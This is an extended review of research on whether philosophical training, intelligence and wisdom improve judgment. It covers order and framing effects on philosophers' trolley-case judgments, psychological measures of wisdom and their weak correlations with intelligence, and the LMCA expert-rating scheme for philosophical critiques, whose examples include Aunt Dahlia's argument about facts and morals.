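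The order of cases also seemed to influence which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, compared with 46% if they had seen Push first. When a second pair of cases was also arranged to push opinion the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a PhD in philosophy and a specialty or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel suggests that in cases like these, philosophers use their skill mainly to choose principles that justify judgments they have already made for other reasons.

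*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), a follow-up by the same two researchers, gave philosophers a better chance to use their expertise. The researchers tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Instead of Push, some participants saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

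Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. The first response saves 200 for certain. The second has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same outcomes described by the number of people who would die. Saving 200 out of 800 is the same as letting 600 die, so the wording shouldn't matter.

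| What people did | Group | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated Push and Switch the same | Everyone | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | Everyone | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Rated either pair the same | Professors specializing in ethics | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| Rated either pair the same | All other philosophers | 42% (Switch first) | 52% (Switch second) |
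| Chose the gamble | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Chose the gamble | Non-philosophers | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

The wording changed philosophers' answers by 47 percentage points, so at least 47% of them must have made a choice that depended on it. The order of the cases moved ratings of Switch by 0.62 standard deviations but ratings of Push by only 0.18, probably because people have firmer opinions about pushing. The effect was larger among ethics professors than among other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one analysis of the trolley cases, order affected philosophers slightly less than non-philosophers, but this difference was not significant either.

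Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the time they spent on the trolley cases, from 49 to 98 seconds on the first one, but the order of the cases still affected their answers just as much. The effect was also as large among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. Rini had asked why people who have taught these cases for years don't just remember their usual answer. Apparently many have no fixed answer and don't realize it, which resembles the bias blind spot.

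### How much the order effects show

The first study's most striking result, the effect of order on philosophers' principles, did not appear in the second study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. But the second study had a different design, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a fair comparison. Still, the evidence that order changes philosophers' judgments about cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

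Some order effects might be reasonable. A person who sees Push first may notice an objection to killing one to save five and correctly apply it to Switch. But a specialist in ethics is unlikely to learn anything from a two-sentence trolley case. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people would then read it the same way the second time, but preferences moved closer to 50% on the second scenario.

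Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that order also affects what people see and hear, and nobody concludes from this that perception is worthless. The important questions are how large and how common the effects are. Bourget and Chalmers's survey is the best evidence on how common they are, because respondents received the questions in varying order. Among philosophers who wouldn't push the man, 33% also refused to flip the switch if they had seen the footbridge case first, compared with about 16% if they hadn't. But Bourget and Chalmers also tested nine other pairs of related questions, such as personal identity and teleportation, and found no significant order effect in any of them. They then checked all 9,900 possible comparisons. Two passed a threshold that about one would be expected to pass by chance, and one of those two was the trolley problem.

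Judgments about trolley cases therefore seem unusually sensitive to question order. Philosophers' views on God or free will don't depend on which question came before, though they may still be wrong. The trolley results are a poor basis for concluding that philosophical opinion in general is unstable.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found some signs that expertise helps. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five moral scenarios, each with a different kind of misleading framing. In one, a man on a pier can make loud noises to lure a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that he should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others read that he should make them, which will result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople's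 agreement but not philosophers'.

Framing also affected philosophers in the disaster problem, which had the largest effect of the five scenarios. Across all five, framing influenced philosophers somewhat less than laypeople, but the difference was not significant. Finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ, and Wiegmann acknowledged in the comments that the shark result would not survive a correction for testing several scenarios. A small general advantage for philosophers is plausible, but Horvath and Wiegmann note that chess players and mathematicians have a much bigger advantage over laypeople in their own fields.

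Horvath and Wiegmann's fourth scenario tested a bias that Tobia and colleagues had reported, in which people judge an action differently depending on whether they or someone else would perform it. The scenario showed no clear effect among philosophers or other people, and another attempt to replicate the bias had also failed. The original result was already odd, because the bias ran in opposite directions in the two groups.

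### Reflection, personality and philosophical views

Philosophers do perform better than other people on some tests of reasoning. In a 2010 study of more than 4,000 people, Jonathan Livengood and colleagues reported that philosophers scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, even after controlling for education. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a 1991 finding by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers.

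Philosophers seem to be better than other people at checking a tempting answer and judging arguments, but about as easily swayed by how a choice is worded. Similarly, in experiments on myside bias, more able people are better at recognizing good arguments but favor their own side just as much. However, the studies of philosophers tested different groups, so nobody has shown that the most reflective philosophers are as susceptible to framing as the rest.

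Some researchers have asked whether traits like reflection predict which views philosophers hold. The philosopher Nick Byrd concludes that philosophers make systematic reasoning errors and that those who make them tend toward certain views. In two studies published in 2022, with about 1,300 philosophers and laypeople in total, Byrd found that more reflective people were more likely to be atheists and to accept sacrificing one person to save five. Most links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared after he controlled for numeracy, personality, philosophical training and other factors, but the link with atheism remained.

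The evidence on personality is mixed. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that extraversion, which is partly heritable, predicted experts' judgments about free will. But David Yaden and Derek Anderson (2021) gave the questions from the first PhilPapers survey to 314 professional philosophers and found little or no sign that personality predicted their views. Philosophers with more interest in numbers, however, were more likely to be consequentialists and to think that the mind is physical. Those who had had a self-transcendent experience were more likely to believe in God.

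Like the link between reflection and atheism in the general public, these correlations can't show which views are right. For example, an interest in numbers might draw people toward science and its account of the mind without making them better at judging that account. But the correlations are a reason to doubt that philosophers reach their views by argument alone.

### Whether studying philosophy improves reasoning

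Livengood and colleagues couldn't tell whether studying philosophy makes people reflective or reflective people choose to study it. In 2025, Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez tried to separate these explanations using records from more than half a million American undergraduates. Philosophy students already had an advantage when they started college, so Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for first-year differences. Philosophy majors still scored higher than students in every other major on verbal reasoning in the GRE and logical reasoning in the LSAT. Philosophy majors also reported better habits of mind, such as looking for evidence and considering other points of view.

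This is the best evidence so far that studying philosophy improves reasoning, but the adjustment for starting ability is unlikely to be perfect. Westfall and Yarkoni's warning about imprecise controls applies here too. If philosophy students begin college 0.40 standard deviations ahead in reasoning and the entrance test has a reliability of .90, adjusting for the test would remove about nine-tenths of the gap, and the remaining 0.04 would look like a benefit of studying philosophy. At a reliability of .80, the remaining gap would be 0.08. Students who were going to improve anyway may also be more likely to choose philosophy, and usually only those considering law school or graduate school take the later tests.

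Earlier research suggests that the benefits may not extend to every kind of problem. In a 1986 study, a 40-hour course in formal logic didn't help undergraduates with card selection problems like the ones Burgoyne and colleagues used. The tests that Prinzing and Vazquez used have answer keys, so even a real improvement on them wouldn't show whether philosophy students get better at weighing considerations about utilitarianism.

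### What a group of able people can and can't show

The surveys are good evidence that high ability and long training aren't enough to make people agree on the hardest conceptual questions, but they don't show that ability makes no difference to how well people think about them. Both sides of the free will debate may have much better reasons for their views than most people could give, and philosophers may have ruled out many bad answers that never appear in a survey. To test this, researchers would have to compare philosophers with people of ordinary ability and score their reasoning instead of their conclusions.

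Even if the most intelligent philosophers judged arguments only a little better than their colleagues, good judgment and intelligence could still be strongly related in the general population. Range restriction and an unreliable test could hide the relationship. If philosophers' intelligence is half as spread out as the general population's, and the test of judgment has a reliability of .50, a correlation of .60 in the general population would shrink to about .25 among philosophers.

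The order and framing experiments have a related limitation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other people who had graduate degrees. The two groups probably differ little in general ability, so the comparison is well suited to testing whether philosophical training helps but reveals almost nothing about whether intelligence does. Horvath and Wiegmann compared philosophers with laypeople. These groups differ in both intelligence and training, so even a clear advantage for the philosophers could have come from either.

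## Wisdom interviews and questionnaires

Wisdom researchers study people of widely varying ability, so range restriction is less of a threat than in studies of philosophers. They pose everyday problems that have no answer key, such as what to tell a friend who wants to leave a marriage. In some studies, judges score the responses, which gives a measure of rated wisdom. In others, people fill in a questionnaire about themselves, which gives a measure of self-reported wisdom.

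Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022) write in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* that there have been almost as many definitions of wisdom as research teams since the first formal measure appeared in 1990. A task force of wisdom researchers formed in 2019 did agree on a common model of wisdom as morally grounded reasoning that balances several viewpoints and recognizes the limits of one's knowledge. But Ardelt (2023) notes that measures of wisdom still differ in how much they emphasize thinking and in whether they cover life in general or a person's own life.

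### The Berlin interviews

In the 1980s Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began to study wisdom as a form of expertise. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom. A Metaheuristic (Pragmatic) to Orchestrate Mind and Virtue Toward Excellence*, define it as expert knowledge about the meaning and conduct of life. Participants hear a short problem and think aloud about it. In one, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and the interviewer asks what one could consider and do. Trained judges score the transcript on five criteria:

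- **Factual knowledge** about human nature, relationships and the usual course of a life.
- **Procedural knowledge**, such as how to give advice and handle decisions.
- **Context**, meaning awareness of how age, culture and historical period affect the problem.
- **Value relativism**, meaning that the speaker acknowledges and tolerates other people's values.
- **Uncertainty**, meaning that the speaker recognizes that nobody has all the relevant information, and knows ways to deal with this.

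Someone who says only that 15 is far too young to marry would get a low score. A high scorer might agree that it is usually a bad idea, but ask whether the girl is terminally ill, has just lost her parents, or lives in a society where people marry at that age.

Judges rate each answer on a seven-point scale by comparing it with an ideal answer. Each judge learns only one criterion, so that a good impression on one doesn't raise the score on another. Reliability for a single criterion has ranged from roughly .7 to .9. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, with averages below the midpoint, according to *Wisdom and Well-Being*.

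Judges who have learned the same ideal will tend to agree even if the ideal is a poor one. Untrained raters are a better check because they get no criteria and give each answer one overall score for wisdom. Dong and colleagues report moderate to large correlations between untrained raters' scores and those of trained judges. The Berlin group also interviewed people nominated as wise, who did about as well as clinical psychologists, a group that tends to score highly. But nominations are a weak criterion. In *Wisdom as Orchestration of Mind and Virtue*, Baltes (2004) observes that people's nominations depend on their culture, profession and religion, and that candidates often lose support once a discussion turns to their faults.

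### Grossmann's measures of wise reasoning

The psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues score people more on how they reason about conflicts than on what they know about life. Participants read a newspaper article about a dispute between groups, or a letter to an advice column, and say how they think the conflict will develop and why. Judges look for six things: considering the perspectives of those involved, expecting change, seeing several ways the conflict could unfold, recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, seeking a compromise, and seeking a resolution.

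Interviews are expensive, so in 2018 Justin Brienza, Grossmann and colleagues published the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which they tested on 4,463 people. Respondents recall a specific conflict, such as a quarrel with a close friend, and write down when it happened and what they thought and felt. They then answer 21 questions about how they reasoned, such as whether they tried to see the conflict from the other person's point of view. Scores on general wisdom questionnaires were related to the bias blind spot and to people's tendency to present themselves favorably, but scores on this scale had no clear relation to either. Recalling a particular event seems to leave less room for flattering generalizations, though people can still remember a quarrel in a way that favors them.

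### Questionnaires about oneself

Other researchers regard wisdom as a set of personal qualities, and ask people whether they have them. Four questionnaires give an idea of the range:

- Monika Ardelt's **Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale** covers insight, reflection and compassion. People lose points for agreeing that ignorance is bliss.
- Jeffrey Webster's **Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale** covers life experience, reminiscence, openness, humor and control of emotions. One item is "I have overcome many painful events in my life".
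- The **Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory** covers spirituality, a sense of connection with the world, and independence from outward sources of identity.
- The **San Diego Wisdom Scale** has 24 items on topics such as giving advice, self-reflection and decisiveness.

Much of this has little to do with good judgment. On Webster's scale, people who have had easy lives will tend to score lower, however well they reason. On the San Diego scale, people lose points for agreeing that they often don't know what to say when asked for advice. Someone who takes hard dilemmas seriously might honestly agree, and a Berlin judge would give them credit for recognizing uncertainty. Treating both scores as measures of one trait called "wisdom" risks the jingle fallacy.

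The structure of these scales can also be unstable. *Exploring the Wisdom Structure* reports an attempt to validate Ardelt's scale with 624 Spanish participants. The researchers couldn't reproduce the original structure and had to create a new short version.

### How strongly wisdom correlates with intelligence

Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis included 56 correlations with intelligence from 17 samples. The table gives its main results, with 95% confidence intervals for intelligence.

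| Measure | Intelligence | Openness | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All rated wisdom** | .15 (.09 to .21) | .18 | .05 |
| Berlin interviews | .22 (.17 to .28) | .21 | −.02 |
| Bremen interviews (about one's own life) | .08 (−.03 to .19) | .13 | .03 |
| Grossmann's interviews | .05 (−.01 to .11) | .04 | .11 |
| **All self-reported wisdom** | .03 (−.05 to .11) | .34 | .04 |
| Ardelt's scale | .08 (−.02 to .19) | .33 | .05 |
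| Webster's scale | .09 (−.01 to .19) | .45 | .07 |
| Self-Transcendence Inventory | −.01 (−.12 to .10) | .29 | .10 |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | −.10 (−.26 to .06) | .19 | −.05 |

Openness is the personality trait of interest in new ideas and experiences. It correlates with both kinds of wisdom, but more strongly with self-reported wisdom, perhaps partly because people report their own openness too.

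Only the Berlin interviews have a clear correlation with intelligence, and it is weak. If the intelligence tests correlate with *g* at a typical .63, the Berlin figure implies a correlation with *g* of about .36, which means *g* would account for about 13% of the variance in Berlin scores, compared with 40% for a typical mental test. Correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation only to about .46, even if the reliability of the Berlin scores were as low as .60.

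Publication bias probably doesn't explain the result. About 41% of the correlations with intelligence came from unpublished work, and the average was .12 for both published and unpublished results.

Wisdom correlated more strongly with crystallized intelligence, which includes vocabulary, than with fluid intelligence (.21 versus .07). This fits the Berlin group's idea that wisdom is partly knowledge, although a large vocabulary could also help people impress the judges. But this pattern isn't uniform. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück et al., 2013) compared four wisdom measures in the same people. Berlin scores correlated at .10 with inductive reasoning and .13 with vocabulary, neither significantly. Ardelt's questionnaire had a higher correlation with inductive reasoning, at .22.

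Age barely correlated with wisdom (.04 across 98 samples), and the correlation was slightly negative (−.11) in samples of older adults. We would expect wisdom to fall steeply in old age if it were mainly fluid intelligence, and to rise if experience alone produced it. However, the studies compared people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations may have hidden a change with age.

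### What else predicts rated wisdom

In *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance* (1997), Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes interviewed 125 adults of varied ages and occupations about three dilemmas and gave them 12 psychological tests. Together, the tests predicted 40% of the variance in rated wisdom. The largest unique share, 15%, came from measures on the border between personality and intelligence, such as creativity and thinking styles. The other 25 percentage points came from intelligence, personality, and overlap between the different kinds of measure.

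This is roughly what Stanovich's model predicts, because thinking styles belong to the reflective mind. But some of the 15% could be intelligence that the tests didn't measure. Testing 125 people on 33 scales also makes it easy to overestimate how much the scales predict together.

The Berlin group found something similar among 90 women, 36 of them clinical psychologists and the rest highly educated women in other jobs. Standard tests of personality and intelligence predicted only 14% of the variance in wisdom scores, with personality predicting more than intelligence. The best predictor was training and practice in clinical psychology. The women's narrow range of intelligence probably hid some of its influence. Clinical psychologists may also have learned to talk about problems in the way that judges trained by psychologists reward.

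### Intelligence as a necessary condition

The correlation could be weak because people need a certain amount of intelligence to reason wisely, but more doesn't help. In 2022 Judith Glück and Andreas Scherpf tested this with necessary condition analysis. If there is such a threshold, nobody with low intelligence should be very wise, so a graph with intelligence along the bottom and wisdom up the side should have an empty top left corner. Many people should still fall in the bottom right corner, since intelligent people can be foolish. Glück and Scherpf concluded that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for a high wisdom rating.

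An empty corner is weak evidence for a threshold, though a threshold is plausible because people have to understand a dilemma before they can say anything wise about it. Suppose 150 people take both tests and the corner covers those in the bottom tenth for intelligence and the top tenth for wisdom. If the two traits were unrelated, the corner would contain 1.5 people on average and would be empty about 22% of the time. With an ordinary correlation of .22 and no threshold, it would be empty about half the time. To show a threshold, researchers would have to find a larger empty area than an ordinary correlation produces, preferably in a sample with many people of low ability.

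If there is a threshold, studies of university students or philosophers would mostly miss it, because nearly all the participants would be above it. The correlation between judgment and intelligence would then depend heavily on who took part.

### A study of older adults

The case for separating wisdom from intelligence also draws on questionnaires. In *Wisdom and fluid intelligence are dissociable in healthy older adults*, Lindbergh, Romero-Kornblum and colleagues (2022) gave the San Diego scale to 141 people with an average age of 76. They were testing the theory that intelligence is central to wisdom against the theory that wisdom is mostly separate because it also involves compassion, emotional control and other social skills.

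Self-reported wisdom correlated at .18 with tests of executive functioning and at .02 with processing speed. The first correlation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age, sex and education. They concluded that fluid intelligence explains less than 5% of the variance in wisdom.

That figure is more precise than the data allow. The confidence interval for the larger correlation runs from .02 to .34, so executive functioning could account for up to 11% of the variance. The participants were healthy volunteers in a study of aging, and probably an able group. Still, the result is consistent with the meta-analysis's finding that self-reported wisdom is only weakly related to intelligence, though this leaves open how closely it is related to judgment.

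### The problem of a good self-image

Dong and colleagues describe a paradox in measuring wisdom by questionnaire. Awareness of one's limitations is supposed to be part of wisdom, but it may lower a person's score.

Their results suggest that a good self-image raises people's scores. Self-reported wisdom correlated at .33 with self-esteem, while rated wisdom correlated at only .03. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, correlated at about .27 with Ardelt's scale and .26 with the Self-Transcendence Inventory, but at .10 with Webster's scale and .01 with the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale.

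Dong and colleagues reply that self-reported wisdom reflects more than an effort to look good. If that effort explained the results, questionnaires that correlated more strongly with social desirability should also have correlated more strongly with personality traits, but the difference was not significant. Dong and colleagues also argue that wise people may have good reason to feel content. Both points are reasonable, but the first rests on few studies, and neither rules out sincere overconfidence. People who wrongly believe they are wise, calm and well liked will say so on every questionnaire.

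The same problem affects research on whether wisdom makes people happier. In *Looking Beyond Linear*, wisdom correlated far more strongly with well-being when measured by questionnaires than by open-ended interviews. *Wisdom and Life Purpose as Predictors of Mental Well-Being* (2026) still states that wisdom increases well-being in older adults. Correlations between questionnaires completed at one time can't establish this, since happier people may describe themselves more favorably.

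Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *A route to well-being* by having raters score people's reasoning for wisdom. In a random sample of 241 Americans, people who reasoned more wisely about social conflicts were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and brooded less. These associations held after the researchers controlled for verbal ability, personality and socioeconomic factors. Intelligence was not associated with well-being.

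The meta-analysis gives little support to the finding that wise reasoning predicts well-being where intelligence doesn't. Across the available studies, scores on Grossmann's interviews correlated at −.01 with happiness and life satisfaction combined, with a confidence interval from −.16 to .14. Well-being is also a questionable criterion for good judgment, because people can be happy or miserable whether or not their conclusions about a question like free will are well supported.

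### Whether wisdom is a stable trait

People reason much more wisely in some situations than in others. Brienza and colleagues found only modest consistency when the same person described different conflicts or answered again later. In experiments published in 2014, Grossmann and Ethan Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship problem than about their own. The gap disappeared when participants thought about their own problem as an outsider would.

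The interview situation can affect Berlin scores just as much. In 1996 Staudinger and Baltes let some participants discuss a problem with someone they knew and then think it over alone before answering, while others only imagined such a conversation. Both groups scored much higher than people who answered in the usual way. The standard interview therefore doesn't measure people's best performance, even though Dong and colleagues plausibly class it as a test of maximal performance.

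Wise reasoning can be a stable trait even if people's scores are only modestly consistent, but researchers would have to observe each person many times to measure it well. For example, if scores for two different conflicts correlate at .30, a single conflict would be a poor measure of how wisely someone usually reasons, but the average over ten conflicts would have a reliability of about .81. Wisdom studies rarely use more than a few problems.

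The low correlations between different measures are harder to dismiss. Dong and colleagues put them at .20 to .40, even though the tests are supposed to measure the same thing. They argue that each measure captures a different part of wisdom, but "wisdom" could also be a single name for several traits.

Even so, the measures may have something in common besides intelligence. Given the correlations in the table, *g* alone should make Berlin scores and Ardelt's questionnaire correlate at only about .05. If openness is the only other thing they share, and is unrelated to *g*, the expected correlation is about .12. An actual correlation of .20 or more would therefore mean that something else contributes to both. It could be good judgment, but it could equally be education, life experience or concern for other people. Correlations between two questionnaires are less informative, because a good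 self-image raises both scores.

### What the judges reward

Rating interviews avoids the self-image problem of questionnaires, but the scores depend on the judges. Fluent speakers may get higher scores because they say more in the same time and sound thoughtful. That could explain why scores correlate with vocabulary, though the correlation would also appear if more knowledgeable people gave better answers. Controlling for transcript length would help, but it would also remove some real differences in quality, since considering three possibilities takes more words than considering one.

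Judges may also favor people who share their values. *Wisdom and value orientations* compares six wisdom measures with participants' own values, such as benevolence and power. Two of the three questionnaires each had five or six significant correlations with values, while the three interview measures had only one in total. If judges were mainly rewarding people with the right values, interview scores should have correlated more strongly with values. Ideas of wisdom also seem fairly similar across cultures. In 2024 a team led by Maksim Rudnev reported that people in 12 countries used the same two dimensions to judge who is wise, reflection and awareness of other people's feelings.

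But neither result answers the objection that values are built into the scoring rules. A Berlin judge gives credit for tolerating different values, so a person who argues that child marriage is wrong in every society could lose points, however good the argument. The Berlin group doesn't treat all values as acceptable, since its definition of wisdom includes concern for the common good. But how far to tolerate other people's values is itself an open conceptual question, and the scoring rules favor one answer to it.

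### How similar life dilemmas are to conceptual questions

Advising a 15-year-old girl who wants to marry resembles answering an open conceptual question. Neither task has an answer key or an agreed method, but some considerations are clearly better than others, and judges can score the reasoning without deciding what the girl should do. Several of the habits that earn points would also help in philosophy. For example, Bob took another perspective when he considered how a utilitarian would explain away the trolley intuition.

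Other habits don't carry over as well. Compromise is often the best way to end a quarrel, but it doesn't make both sides partly right about whether God exists. Handling life dilemmas well also takes knowledge of how people behave, and advisers, unlike philosophers, sometimes find out whether they were right.

Intelligence might matter more for conceptual questions than for life dilemmas, because thought experiments require more cognitive decoupling, such as keeping track of strange assumptions. Seeing that a teenager might regret an early marriage doesn't require this. So the correlation of .22 between intelligence and wisdom in the Berlin interviews could easily be too low for questions about utilitarianism, even if it is accurate for wisdom.

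A more basic difference is that wisdom judges mostly score the range of things a person considers. Good judgment also requires weighing them correctly, and someone could mention culture, uncertainty and everyone's feelings without working out which matters most. The five criteria also don't cover whether a point is relevant to the problem as stated. For example, Carol could get credit for seeing utilitarianism in a wider context, even though Alice had already ruled out infinite populations.

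## Expert ratings of philosophical arguments

Carol's objection didn't apply to what Alice had said, and the wisdom criteria don't cover mistakes of that kind. Cooper and colleagues devised a rating scheme that does. Experts read a text that takes a position, then a critique that tries to refute it. Among other things, they score how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks. Alice's utilitarianism for finite populations doesn't depend on what happens in infinite ones, so Carol's objection would score close to zero on this point, however well she argued it.

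### Why arguments might be easier to judge than conclusions

The scheme assumes that people disagree less when evaluating philosophical arguments than when evaluating conclusions. Cooper and colleagues add that arguments are easier to judge when raters know the context, such as what the other side has already assumed or answered, and that judging one feature at a time is sometimes easier.

Bob and Carol's objections show why it helps to rate features of an argument separately. Bob's trolley case challenges the core of utilitarianism, but it will always rest on an intuition that a utilitarian can reject. Carol's problem of infinite populations is much harder to dispute but less central to the theory. People who disagree about which objection is better might still agree that Bob's is more central and Carol's is harder to dispute.

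Cooper and colleagues concede that their assumption is hard to justify in theory. In its support, they note that few big philosophical debates have been settled, but that both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This shows that philosophers agree on which arguments deserve attention, but not that they agree on how strong those arguments are. For example, utilitarians and their critics both teach the trolley problem but draw opposite lessons from it.

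### The dataset and its seven scores

In September 2025 the dataset contained 951 critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026 Cooper and colleagues had expanded it to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and named it LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Its main purpose is to test language models, but people provide the ratings. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. In the 2025 version, most positions came from books, magazines, blogs, online forums and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of that version's critiques. Rating a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

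Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
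| Single issue | Does it stick to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

The rubric gives centrality a roughly numerical meaning. Suppose someone holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, that either would be enough for Z, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. If X is false, the chance of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about one-third. Similarly, a strength of .50 means that someone who had fully believed the claims under attack should now be about half as confident in them.

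Multiplying centrality by strength gives an estimate of how far the critique refutes the whole position. Raters start from this product when choosing the overall score, then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation in a rambling, error-filled text might get only .50.

Other rules limit the influence of raters' own knowledge and opinions. A rater who had already thought of an objection must not mark it down for being obvious. If a position is ambiguous, the critique should work against every plausible reading. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this", earns no credit for strength. These rules make it easier for raters to agree, but some are debatable. For example, a philosopher who thinks expert opinion is evidence could reasonably object to the rule about authority.

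### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset claims to refute this with a short argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Both premises look factual, since one is a report of a belief and the other is a claim that certain beliefs are true.

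One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and .05. The word appears in the premise only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept that she believes otherwise.

Another critique targets premise 2 and received ratings of .95, 1 and 1. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the argument reaches a moral conclusion only by starting from a moral premise.

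According to both critiques, the argument is valid but does not get from facts to morals, so a rater who rewarded only that conclusion would have given both high scores. The separate scores also show that all three raters found the same fault in the critique of premise 1. They judged it clear and directed at something essential, but wrong, giving it 1 for both centrality and clarity but no more than .10 for strength and .20 for correctness.

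This is an unusually easy case, because whether a report of a moral belief is a moral claim is close to a question of logic. A more typical example concerns approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. One claim in the position is that this system lets people vote honestly without having to think strategically. One critique is that someone who likes both A and B, but A slightly more, and hates C should vote only for A if C has no chance of winning.

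Four raters gave this critique strength scores from .55 to .94 and centrality scores from .33 to .50, but their overall scores all fell between .27 and .35. One rater saw a strong attack on a minor claim (.94 × .34 = .32) and another saw a weaker attack on a more important one (.67 × .50 = .34), but they roughly agreed on how much damage it did. This ambiguity is so common that Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on the product of the two scores.

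### How closely the raters agreed

To test agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23, all without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their differences, in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours and also in writing, and revised their scores. They were told to change a score only because of a point about the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

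The distance between two sets of ratings of a critique is a weighted sum of the differences between them, where Δ is the size of the difference on each score:

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality} \times \text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

If a critique is very unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count. A distance of 0 means identical ratings, and 1 is the maximum. On the critique of Aunt Dahlia's premise 1, two of the raters differed only on correctness, by .20, so their distance was .02. The table shows the raters' average distance from the final average rating. Each range runs from the closest rater to the most distant one.

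| Ratings | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | .081 to .127 | .064 to .149 |
| After discussion | .058 to .069 | .044 to .065 |

Before any discussion, a typical rater's scores differed from the eventual consensus by about 10 points out of 100. On the full set, every rater was closer to the consensus than the best language model of the time.

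The figures after discussion slightly understate the disagreement, because each person's own rating is part of the average. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of the other three is about a third larger, which would turn .069 into .092. Pairs of raters also differed more than the table suggests. On 209 critiques both had rated, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by .139. Two other colleagues' ratings differed from Cooper's by .151 and .159 on smaller sets.

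The LMCA benchmark now uses a simpler measure, which Epoch AI describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. The team estimates from the agreement among experts that the highest achievable correlation is about .85. Even an ideal judge couldn't reach 1, because the experts' ratings contain random error.

Squaring the ceiling of .85 gives the reliability of the experts' ratings, about .72. That is good for judgments about philosophy, but it depends on the mix of critiques. Raters can easily tell a hopeless critique from an excellent one, so a dataset with many such pairs will show high agreement. In the 2025 version, the average overall score was only a little above .30, and the critiques from language models were disproportionately weak. If the standard deviation of the critiques' true quality were half as large and the raters' errors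 stayed the same, the reliability would fall from .72 to about .39.

The errors might even grow. Cooper and colleagues found strength scores between about .20 and .80 the hardest to settle, and sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason why two people's scores in this range differed. Most serious objections to a well-known philosophical theory probably fall in that range, since a decisive objection would have ended the debate.

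### What the raters disagreed about

Most of the large disagreements were about what a text meant or how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. One position was a blog post by Oesterheld, and the raters debated what its main conclusion was, even though Oesterheld was one of them.

They also disagreed about how much background knowledge to assume. In one example, the position is that choosing an embryo because it will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. A different embryo would have become a different child, so the deaf child isn't worse off. Many people find this view of wrongdoing appealing at first, but philosophers have raised well-known objections to it. A rater who considers only the critique itself will give it a higher score than one who takes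 those objections into account. The team tried to strike a balance between the two approaches but didn't always agree on the right one.

Cooper and colleagues see these difficulties as support for their claim about context, because a position that spells out its background leaves less to interpret. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it directly. They could add context to some of the disputed texts and see whether new raters agree more.

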